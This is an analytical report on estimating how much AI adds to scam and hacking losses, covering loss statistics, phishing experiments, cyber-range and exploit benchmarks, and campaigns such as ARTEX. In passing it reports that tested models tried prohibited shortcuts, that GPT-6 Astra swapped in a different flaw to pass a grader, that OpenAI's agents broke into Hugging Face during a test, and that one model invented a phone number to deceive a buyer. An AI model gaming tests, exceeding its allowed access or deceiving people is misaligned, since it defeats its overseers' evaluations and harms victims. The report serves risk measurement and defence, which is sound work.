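Legis1, a site that covers Congress, put the worldwide cost of scams in 2025 at $442 billion. This widely circulated figure is 21 times the FBI's total for all online crime. Some of the gap is legitimate, because the FBI relies on complaints, which come mainly from Americans. But the FBI's total is based on about a million complaints and published definitions, so a critic can see what it leaves out. It is much harder to tell how much of a single worldwide total was measured and how much was assumed.

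The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) shows how a total from complaints can lead to a much larger estimate. The consumer advocacy group estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans $119 billion in 2024, when the FBI recorded $16.6 billion. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the group's updated estimates for 2025 of $148.2 billion overall, $80.7 billion for crimes involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Each 2025 estimate is about 7.1 times the matching FBI figure.

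The group therefore seems to have used one multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims report 14% of losses whatever the crime. The FTC's evidence suggests that the rate varies a lot with the size of the loss. A constant multiplier also adds no information about trends, because the estimate rises by the same percentage as the complaints, in this case about 26%. The $148 billion could still be close to the truth, since it falls within the FTC's range for the previous year. It would also be about a third of the $442 billion, which is a high share for a country with roughly a quarter of the world's economy, but not absurd.

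Surveys can inflate totals in a different way. Suppose a security company asks 10,000 adults how much they lost to scams and scales the answers up to a country of 250 million. Each respondent then stands for 25,000 people. If one types $50,000 instead of $5,000, the mistake adds more than $1.1 billion to the national total. A company that sells protection has little reason to look for errors that inflate the total, so an estimate from a vendor that doesn't publish its method should not go into a baseline.

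Even careful agencies can count some money twice. The FBI removes duplicate complaints as far as it can, but it warns that its $1.4 billion figure for recovery scams, in which criminals promise to get a victim's stolen money back, may include what the victim lost in the original scam.

### Growth that AI may not explain

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but the yearly figures are about equally consistent with AI having a large effect and with it having almost none. The fastest percentage growth was in 2021 (64%) and 2022 (49%), and ChatGPT was not available until the end of November 2022. Losses then grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, however, the two largest increases came in 2024 and 2025.

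There are other causes. More than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, which victims can send abroad in large sums and have little chance of recovering. The FTC attributes the rise in its own figures largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Changes in reporting also affect the figures. The FTC cites two economists who found that making its complaint website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports.

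British figures have had the same problem. In the year to June 2026, fraud reports from the banking trade body UK Finance rose by 79%, which the ONS attributes mainly to closer engagement with the body's members. In the year to March 2025, recorded computer misuse offences rose by 36%, while the ONS survey found that actual incidents had fallen by 32%. An analyst who saw only the recorded offences might have wrongly concluded that AI was increasing computer misuse.

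### How an incident comes to be called AI-enabled

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. A complaint only has to mention AI to be counted, so the figures mostly reflect what victims believed or happened to mention.

Scam victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages they received, even after months of correspondence. The FBI notes that losses reported in AI-related investment complaints came to $632 million, against more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be right, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers were not using AI.

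Victims' complaints can also mention AI when the scammer didn't use it. A victim may think a polished email was machine-written when a fluent human wrote it. Or the scam may have been about AI, which is a popular lure. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much money customers could make with their AI products, and a complaint about such a company would mention AI even if nobody had used a model to deceive anyone. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints could therefore be too high or too low, though for text-based scams it is probably too low.

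Investigators can instead look for forensic traces, such as malware that contacts a language model while it runs. The FBI describes fake job interviews in which the lips do not match the voice and coughs do not match the picture. Such traces produce some false alarms, because a bad connection can cause similar faults and honest programmers also use AI-written code. Missed cases are the larger error, because ordinary text carries no reliable mark of its origin and good fakes leave fewer traces than bad ones. A count based on traces could therefore fall as the technology improves, even while criminals use it more.

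A developer's own logs are the best evidence that somebody used a particular model. They contain the requests and answers, and often show a pattern over weeks. They don't cover other companies' models or open-weight models running on criminals' own computers, so they miss many crimes. They also include attempts that harmed nobody, and they rarely record the outcome, which is why OpenAI could only infer what the Russian-speaking operator had built.

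All three methods also fail to separate crimes that used AI from crimes that AI made possible. If a scammer corrects the grammar of one message with a chatbot and then steals $100,000, the whole $100,000 becomes an AI-enabled loss, even though the chatbot may have contributed almost nothing to the theft. The $893 million is therefore not an estimate of what AI added to crime, even if every victim who mentioned AI was right about it.

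### Banned accounts and incident databases

Developers' reports on misuse are most useful for showing what criminals try. They can reveal a new method before victims complain. Official assessments also draw on some of these reports and on those of security companies. EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* notes that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used industry reporting for an example of AI agents testing malware. GAO also found no widely accepted measures for comparing how well generative AI performs in attack and in defence.

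A count of banned accounts is much less informative, because it can rise either when detection improves or when misuse grows. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for fraud one year and 3,000 the next. Perhaps 10,000 fraudsters used the model each year and the developer went from catching 10% of them to catching 30%. Or perhaps it caught 10% both years and the number of fraudsters tripled.

The number of bans also has no fixed relation to the number of victims. One fraudster may open 50 accounts, or a gang may share one. Some bans come before anyone loses money and others after a gang has stolen millions. A developer may ban nobody because it has no criminal users or because it isn't looking for them. To turn bans into a harm rate, a developer would need to estimate how many malicious accounts it missed and get banks or police to match a sample of accounts to actual losses.

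Public incident databases have a different weakness. Hoffmann explains that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects reports of harm involving AI, depends on journalism, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention and does not show how common each kind is. It indexed more than 1,200 incidents between November 2020 and October 2025, while the FBI received over 18 times as many AI-related complaints in 2025 alone. A single entry may describe one victim or combine many related cases.

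Such a database can still prove that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, and it preserves details of how. This is enough to refute a developer who calls that misuse purely theoretical. But a rise in entries may only mean that editors have become more interested in AI.

### A baseline for cryptocurrency investment fraud

A usable baseline covers one harm, one population and one period. Cryptocurrency investment fraud is a good candidate because it causes larger losses than any other crime in the FBI's figures and depends on long conversations, which a language model can plausibly help with. Scammers befriend a victim online, show fake profits on a fake trading platform and charge invented taxes when the victim tries to withdraw. In 2025 the FBI received 61,559 complaints, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint.

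The total depends on what share of the losses victims report:

| Share of losses reported | Total losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All | $7.2 billion |
| Half | $14.5 billion |
| One fifth | $36 billion |
| 6.7%, the FTC's rate for losses over $1,000 | $108 billion |

The last row is probably too high, since the 6.7% comes from cases with far smaller losses and people who lose $117,000 have more reason to complain. The first row is probably too low, although some victims may inflate their losses by including the fake profits they saw on screen. A range of $7 billion to $36 billion seems reasonable for now, but its upper end is a judgement. Police could test it by repeating the FTC study with customer records from a seized scam platform, checking how many victims had complained and how much they had lost.

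The baseline should also include the number of complaints and the losses of the most exposed group. People aged 60 and over made 13,685 of these complaints and lost $2.8 billion, an average of about $202,000 each. The baseline should also state that the 2025 figures already include whatever scammers gained from existing AI models. A 2021 baseline would leave out most of that gain, but comparing later figures with it would count every other change since then as an effect of AI.

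Even a baseline this specific cannot isolate the effect of one model. Reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 25% in 2025. If victims had gone from reporting 20% of their losses to reporting 25%, reported losses would have risen that much without any additional fraud. An extra $50 million in losses caused by a new model would be less than 1% of the reported total, far too little to detect among changes of that size. A developer with a limit of $50 million would therefore have to estimate the model's uplift directly.

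## Estimating what AI adds to scams and fraud

One way to estimate uplift is to break a scam into steps, work out which steps a model makes cheaper or more effective, and test those steps on people. Most scams have five steps: finding targets, making contact, building trust, getting the victim to pay, and moving the money out of reach. A model could be very good at building trust and still add little to losses if the scammer has no account to receive the payment.

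### What a model changes at each step

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work by gangs. The compounds run romance-baiting scams, a form of cryptocurrency investment fraud that starts with a fake friendship or courtship.

Workers find targets through "wrong number" texts and fake dating profiles, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. A model can research people from public web pages and write thousands of different opening messages in almost any language. It can't supply the profiles, which gangs often register with bought identities for $70 to $100 each.

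Winning a victim's trust takes weeks or months of messages and most of the labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contacting victims and gaining their trust, mostly from scripts. All 34 insiders who discussed AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a model running a whole scam. The main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

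Senior staff take over to extract the money. They often let the victim withdraw a little real money first, then press for larger deposits. Insiders considered this stage too important to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of work.

AI changes how scammers move the money less than it changes the other stages of a scam. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes how scammers commonly use *mule accounts*, whose owners forward the money, often without realising it is stolen. A model can write the fake job advert that recruits a mule, but somebody still has to hold an account that passes the bank's identity checks.

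### Phishing tests on real people

Researchers have mostly tested the contact step, because a click on a link is easy to count and does no harm. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, and 12% clicked the link. The second group received an email that human experts had written for the whole group, and 54% clicked. For the third group, a model researched each person online and wrote an individual email, and 54% again clicked. The fourth group's emails were made the same way, except that a human could correct the model's work, and 56% clicked.

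The model's uplift was therefore 42 percentage points over ordinary spam and zero over an expert. Which comparison is right depends on the criminal, because someone who could only have sent spam gains a lot, while a skilled fraudster mainly saves the roughly 34 minutes it took to research and write a personal email by hand. With only about 25 people in each group, the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the model and the experts. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an earlier test on 112 people, in which 37% clicked on GPT-4's emails and 74% on emails written using an expert method, so the gap seems to have closed quickly.

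AI did worse in a much larger field test. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About 4% clicked on generic emails, 10.0% on emails that models had personalised, and 24.2% on emails that a researcher had personalised by hand.

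Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but this probably exaggerates its effect. Everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. About 600 people with public information got generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked, so the fairer comparison is between that 6% and the 10% who clicked on personalised emails. The study used modest open-weight models, and stronger ones might have done better. The university warned staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered the click rates, and let the emails past its spam filter, which probably raised them.

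More personal detail does not always help the scammer. In the German test, people with the most public information about them clicked on personalised emails about half as often as the others. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails with four levels of detail about their jobs and colleagues. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that a worker would choose to open the link, but wrong or out-of-place details made people suspicious.

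The evidence on older people is more limited. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 (11%) clicked. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the test shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but doesn't measure how much AI adds.

None of these tests measured money lost. Researchers can't steal people's savings to test a scam, and even milder tests face ethical limits. The German university's administration insisted on warning its staff. Francia and colleagues used a survey because a field test would have meant sending highly personal, deceptive messages to real workplaces. Most researchers therefore count clicks, and nobody has a good estimate of how many clicks lead to a theft.

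### When a target is worth the effort

A scam is profitable when the share of targets who pay, multiplied by the gain from each, exceeds the cost per target. Heiding and colleagues estimated these quantities for their emails, using a gain of $136 per victim and assuming that 2.35% of people who click lose money. They took the second figure from the rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers.

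At a 54% click rate, each email would bring in about $1.72. Half an hour of an expert's time, at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, costs $2.74, so an email written by an expert loses about a dollar. An automated email costs about 14 cents, including a minute of human attention, and makes a profit of about $1.58. The expert would need to get at least $215 from each victim to avoid a loss, while automated emails could be profitable at anything above about $11 per victim.

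These profits depend heavily on the assumptions. At the 10% click rate of the German test, the automated email would bring in 32 cents and still be profitable. But if only 0.6% of clicks led to a theft, the low end of Heiding and colleagues' range, it would bring in 8 cents and lose money.

A human writer can get more clicks per email than a model and still cost more per click. In the German test, the researcher spent seven minutes on each personalised email, which would cost 64 cents at the Russian wage, or $2.64 per click. The models' emails cost 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click.

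AI can also carry on scam conversations cheaply. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the item is free, the buyer pays $70 for delivery, and nothing arrives. Each model also played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 61% of 1,200 simulated conversations. That rate is a poor guide to real people, who may be much harder to persuade than a model playing a buyer. The cost is more informative, at no more than $18 for both sides of all 1,200 conversations, or 1.5 cents each.

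At that price, a scammer breaks even if one conversation in about 4,700 ends in a $70 payment. With a worker who costs $2 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation, the scammer would need one in 210. These figures leave out the cost of the marketplace and payment accounts, which Squire did not test, but they show how AI could make a long conversation worthwhile for a theft of $70.

The results depend heavily on the model. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got paid in 99 of its 120 conversations, sometimes after inventing a phone number to reassure a wary buyer.

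### Why a scam letter might be crude on purpose

Before language models, the time it took to correspond with people may have made unconvincing scam letters profitable. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that a scammer wastes effort on everyone who replies but never pays. A far-fetched letter about West African riches puts off most sensible people, so those who answer it are unusually likely to pay. A more convincing letter would attract more victims, but also many more people who would reply and never pay.

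Suppose a scammer can send a million copies of either a crude letter or a polished one, and each victim pays $2,000. The reply rates here are invented, and the cost of sending the letters is left out:

| | Crude letter | Polished letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | $18,000 | −$60,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 10 cents | $19,990 | $39,500 |

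The crude letter is far more profitable when a conversation costs $20 of a worker's time. At 10 cents per conversation, the polished letter earns about twice as much as the crude one. The two are equally profitable at about $4.

Crude letters should therefore become less common as AI lowers the cost of conversation, and bad spelling will become a less useful warning sign. But Herley's broader point, that scammers have to avoid wasting scarce resources on people who won't pay, still holds. The scarce resource may now be the senior staff who extract the money, or accounts that a bank will close after a complaint. A gang can let a model talk to everyone and pass on only the most promising targets, using the conversation to filter people as the letter used to.

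Defenders can exploit this too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes AI agents that pose as victims to engage scammers. Such an agent would use very few of an automated scam's resources at first, but if it got through the filter, it could waste hours of a senior scammer's time.

### Winning someone's trust over a week

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust over several days. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online, and each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a model pretending to be one, with typing delays and small typos. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, 46% complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. The volunteers also gave the model higher trust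 scores.

These percentages amount to about ten people against four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and, in the compounds, face violence if they miss quotas. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may not have been equally appealing. On the other hand, the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones. The result is decent evidence that a model can build trust at least as well as a briefly trained person, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform a professional or that someone who installs a free app would also hand over their savings.

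The ethics board approved the deception because it judged the risks to be no greater than those of everyday online messaging. A test with real losses would not meet that standard. Simulations avoid this problem but are less realistic. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which studies long scam dialogues between models, acknowledges that role-play cannot fully capture how unpredictable real people are. Better evidence might come from a seized scam compound, if investigators could match its chat logs to victims' losses before and after the gang started using a model.

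### Cloned voices and faces

A suspicious victim could once ask for a video call to check who they were talking to. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers in the compounds now routinely use face-swapping on brief video calls to pose as the person in the profile.

In Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Besides the deepfakes, the fraudsters needed working bank accounts and a company whose controls would let the transfers through.

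People are not reliable at spotting fake voices either. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic clips to 529 people, who recognised 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The detection rate in a real scam is probably lower, because victims, unlike the participants, don't know to expect fakes, and synthetic voices have improved since the study.

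### India's warning about payment fraud

On 20 November 2026 CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, warned on its *Advisories* page of unauthorised payments at Indian organisations. It said attackers had altered the business records or approval chains that determine who gets paid, and the organisations' own payment systems had then sent the money. The targets included technology companies that support government-linked payments and platforms that pay vendors.

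The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) attributes these payments to AI-assisted attacks, but CERT-In's advisory does not state that the attackers in the payment cases used AI. It treats those cases separately from the AI-driven intrusion tools that the agency also found.

CERT-In does link attacks to AI in other warnings. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used AI tools to break into financial firms, and large parts of the attack needed little human help. According to CERT-In, such tools cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours in one campaign against Indian organisations.

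CERT-In has not published the losses, so its warning contains no estimate of uplift. But it describes a kind of fraud that experiments on persuasion would miss, in which an attacker changes the record of who is owed money. The attacker doesn't have to win anyone's trust, and the payment may pass all the usual checks, though the attacker still needs somewhere to receive it.

### Whether losses will grow as fast as capability

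Scam losses may well rise steadily as models improve. Most of the work in a romance-baiting scam is writing messages, and cost is the main reason gangs haven't automated it. Automated scams would also be harder for police to shut down than a compound full of workers, because a model can run from anywhere. If this is right, a test of how well a model holds a conversation should be a fair guide to the harm it will add.

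The case against a large increase is that the steps still done by people limit the total number of victims. Suppose the Myanmar division automated all its contact and trust-building work and moved everyone into the remaining 13% of roles. It could then handle at most 7.7 times as many victims (1 divided by 0.13), however good the model was. The real increase would probably be smaller, since many of the workers could not easily learn the senior jobs.

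The need to launder money limits scams less than it first appears. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so laundering capacity is already large. Scammers also recruit money mules through fake jobs and romances, and a model that is good at deceiving victims should be good at this too.

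Bank checks can stop a scam that has succeeded at every earlier step. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. Banks find it harder to spot a scam when the victim authorises the payment, because the device and password look normal. They also rarely bear the loss. A US Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* found that the three largest banks behind Zelle, a payment service, reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

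Message filters have a similar gap. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is far too few to show that false positives are rare. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested on romance-baiting conversations caught none of them.

Victims' attention and money are also limited. Scams and cyberattacks have already targeted nine in ten Americans, according to CBS News, so few new targets remain. Romance scammers who target the same person compete for the same savings, and some of what an AI-run scam steals would otherwise have gone to another scammer. Ten times as many scam conversations should therefore produce much less than ten times the losses.

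These limits seem to constrain large scams more than small ones. A $70 delivery scam needs no senior staff and little laundering, so it could grow until marketplaces and payment apps block the scammers' accounts. But if a model helped scammers steal $70 each from a million more people, national losses would rise by only $70 million, about 1% of the cryptocurrency investment fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025.

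Losses from large investment scams seem more likely to rise in jumps, for example when models become good enough to handle the final step of taking the victim's money. A developer should therefore estimate extra victims and extra dollars lost separately, and state which step of the scam it expects to limit each. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to do this by breaking the risk of phishing into variables that researchers can measure separately.

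## Estimating what AI adds to hacking

Researchers can measure hacking more directly than fraud, because they can break into their own test computers as often as they like without harming anyone. By late 2026, models had taken control of well-defended networks in such tests without human help. Yet in most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described, the attackers used cheaper models to exploit weaknesses that the victims could have fixed long before. Anyone setting a threshold has to work out whether the test results or the attacks described so far matter more for the harm it is meant to limit.

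### From search to theft

Most intrusions follow roughly the same course. The attacker searches for targets, for example by scanning the internet for out-of-date software, and gets in through a flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. This usually gives them an ordinary account on an unimportant machine, so they look for a way to gain administrator privileges, then move through the network to the systems that matter. There they copy data, lock files or redirect payments. A criminal still has to turn that into income, often through extortion.

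A model can increase the damage in three ways. It can let a gang attack more organisations, raise the chance that each attack works, or give the gang access to targets it could not have entered at all. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 small firms a year, gets into 1% of them and does $50,000 of damage each time:

| What the model adds | Break-ins | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $500,000 |
| Five times as many attempts | 50 | $2.5 million |
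| Three times the chance of success | 30 | $1.5 million |
| One break-in at a bank, costing $20 million | 11 | $20.5 million |

The effects of more attempts and a higher success rate multiply, so a model that provided both would lead to 150 break-ins and $7.5 million of damage. The break-in at the bank would still cause more damage than all 150 combined.

A gang can attack more small firms with any model that is cheap and competent at routine work, including one it runs on its own computers. Breaking into a bank may require one of the best models, which for now are closed, so their developers can monitor how they are used.

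### Why testers gave up on capture-the-flag

In a *capture-the-flag* test, the tester hides a string of text, the flag, inside a system with a deliberate flaw. A model that returns the flag has normally exploited the flaw, so the test is easy to grade. These tests measured whether a model knew standard techniques and could apply them to one small, self-contained problem.

A flag is not perfect proof of skill, because the model may have cheated to get it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked five of them for cheating on such tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

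The larger problem was that the models became too good for the tests. Earlier in 2026, AISI's narrow tasks could still tell models apart. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it had retired its own capture-the-flag test as *saturated*, meaning that strong models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Even a perfect score was weak evidence about real attacks, because the puzzle's author guaranteed a solution and nobody was defending the system.

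### Turning known flaws into working attacks

Newer tests use flaws from real software. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to running any program the attacker chooses.

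When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, four of the nine models tested stalled early, and another four gained partial control inside V8 but rarely got further. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview usually did get further, and then completed the final stage in about 18 of 21 cases.

Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI cautions that contamination may have inflated the score, because Astra could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that to take control, and the grader gave it full marks.

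OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took full control much more often than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test it also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had published, which OpenAI is reporting to V8's maintainers. These are the best evidence that Astra was doing more than remembering, since its training data could hardly have described them.

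*ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 real flaws that a model can attack with standard defences on or off. OpenAI used a version with 869 flaws, including 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. An attack counts as a success only if the model runs its own code on the target and a second model confirms that the attack used the intended flaw, so Astra's substitution in ExploitBench would not have counted. Astra outperformed Sol here too. OpenAI's agents were running this test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the updated version keeps the test environment offline.

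Neither benchmark requires a model to find the flaw itself. To test that, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a build lacking some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

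Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34, but Astra never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven most difficult challenges.

The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it run up to 64 copies of itself at once, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. For now, this kind of uplift against hardened targets may therefore be limited mainly to well-funded groups that can spend heavily on each target.

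### Breaking into a whole network

An intrusion usually involves getting through several barriers, and an exploit gets an attacker through only one. AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole intrusion on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, had weak defences and a planted 32-step route. No publicly released model finished it before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts.

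AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted attack route. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

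AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI launched in November and also rated Critical, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 about once in 20 tries, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. It is still a very large improvement over Sol, which OpenAI had released only that summer.

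The time and cost per success also fell quickly. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A human specialist would probably charge more than $168 for a morning's work.

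AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and had disabled a Windows feature that protects passwords because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The range had automatic protection on each machine, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. A faulty router setting let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

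The test is strong evidence that these models can gain administrator privileges once inside a well-built network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in. It ended before any theft or damage, so it provides no evidence about those stages. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The result could be too high, but it could also be too low, because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve performance.

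KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's view that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards.

### Two attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025

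Real attacks provide evidence on the stages that tests leave out. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. The model helped at almost every stage. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get in, chose which data to copy, and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

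The case shows that a model can support a whole extortion campaign. We can't calculate uplift from it, because nobody knows how many of the 17 targets the same criminal could have attacked without the model.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from searching to breaking in. Claude's output sometimes listed passwords as obtained that did not work, so the attackers had to check it.

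The share of work that AI does is easy to mistake for uplift. As in the scam compounds, the work left to people limits the gain. If they still do 10 to 20% of it, the same team could attack at most five to ten times as many targets. AI's share of the work also doesn't show whether each attack was more likely to succeed, and the small number of victims suggests that most attacks failed.

### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

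Both of those campaigns used a closed model, and Anthropic could ban the accounts once it noticed them. ARTEX removed much of that control. It is a free program that connects to almost any language model and directs it through an intrusion, from the first search to the theft of data. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing defences. The engineer later withdrew it and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation.

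The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals and state hackers had used the tool against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and many others. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The FBI said the tool let people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once.

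"Under three hours" describes the fastest cases, and the FBI gave no average or comparison with human attackers. The number of people who use the tool is also unknown. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and many attackers presumably keep theirs hidden.

The alert is more informative about which models attackers choose. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, because they were capable enough, relatively cheap, and showed no obvious resistance when the attacker called the work a security test. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models, then using those keys to run models for further thefts at almost no cost to themselves.

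In a second notice on 5 December, the FBI presented ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI named no victims, but said the campaigns had run since at least October and had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world.

One known victim is the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) says that staff systems, including those for payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, were reportedly disrupted for more than 10 days. The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, and the news outlet POLITICO identified it as ARTEX.

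The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand, so the known harm was mostly disruption, which a count of stolen money would not include. The Commission caused some of this disruption itself by taking several services offline to protect them.

### More attacks on the same weaknesses

In November 2026, the NCSC reported a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would lack. This suggests that better models do not lead to more harm mainly by defeating stronger defences. If they did, investigators should be finding new kinds of flaw in the systems that attackers enter.

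Attackers could now afford to do more work. The agents searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC attributed the low cost to attack tools such as ARTEX, combined with either cheap open models or unauthorised access to closed models, bought from illegal resellers.

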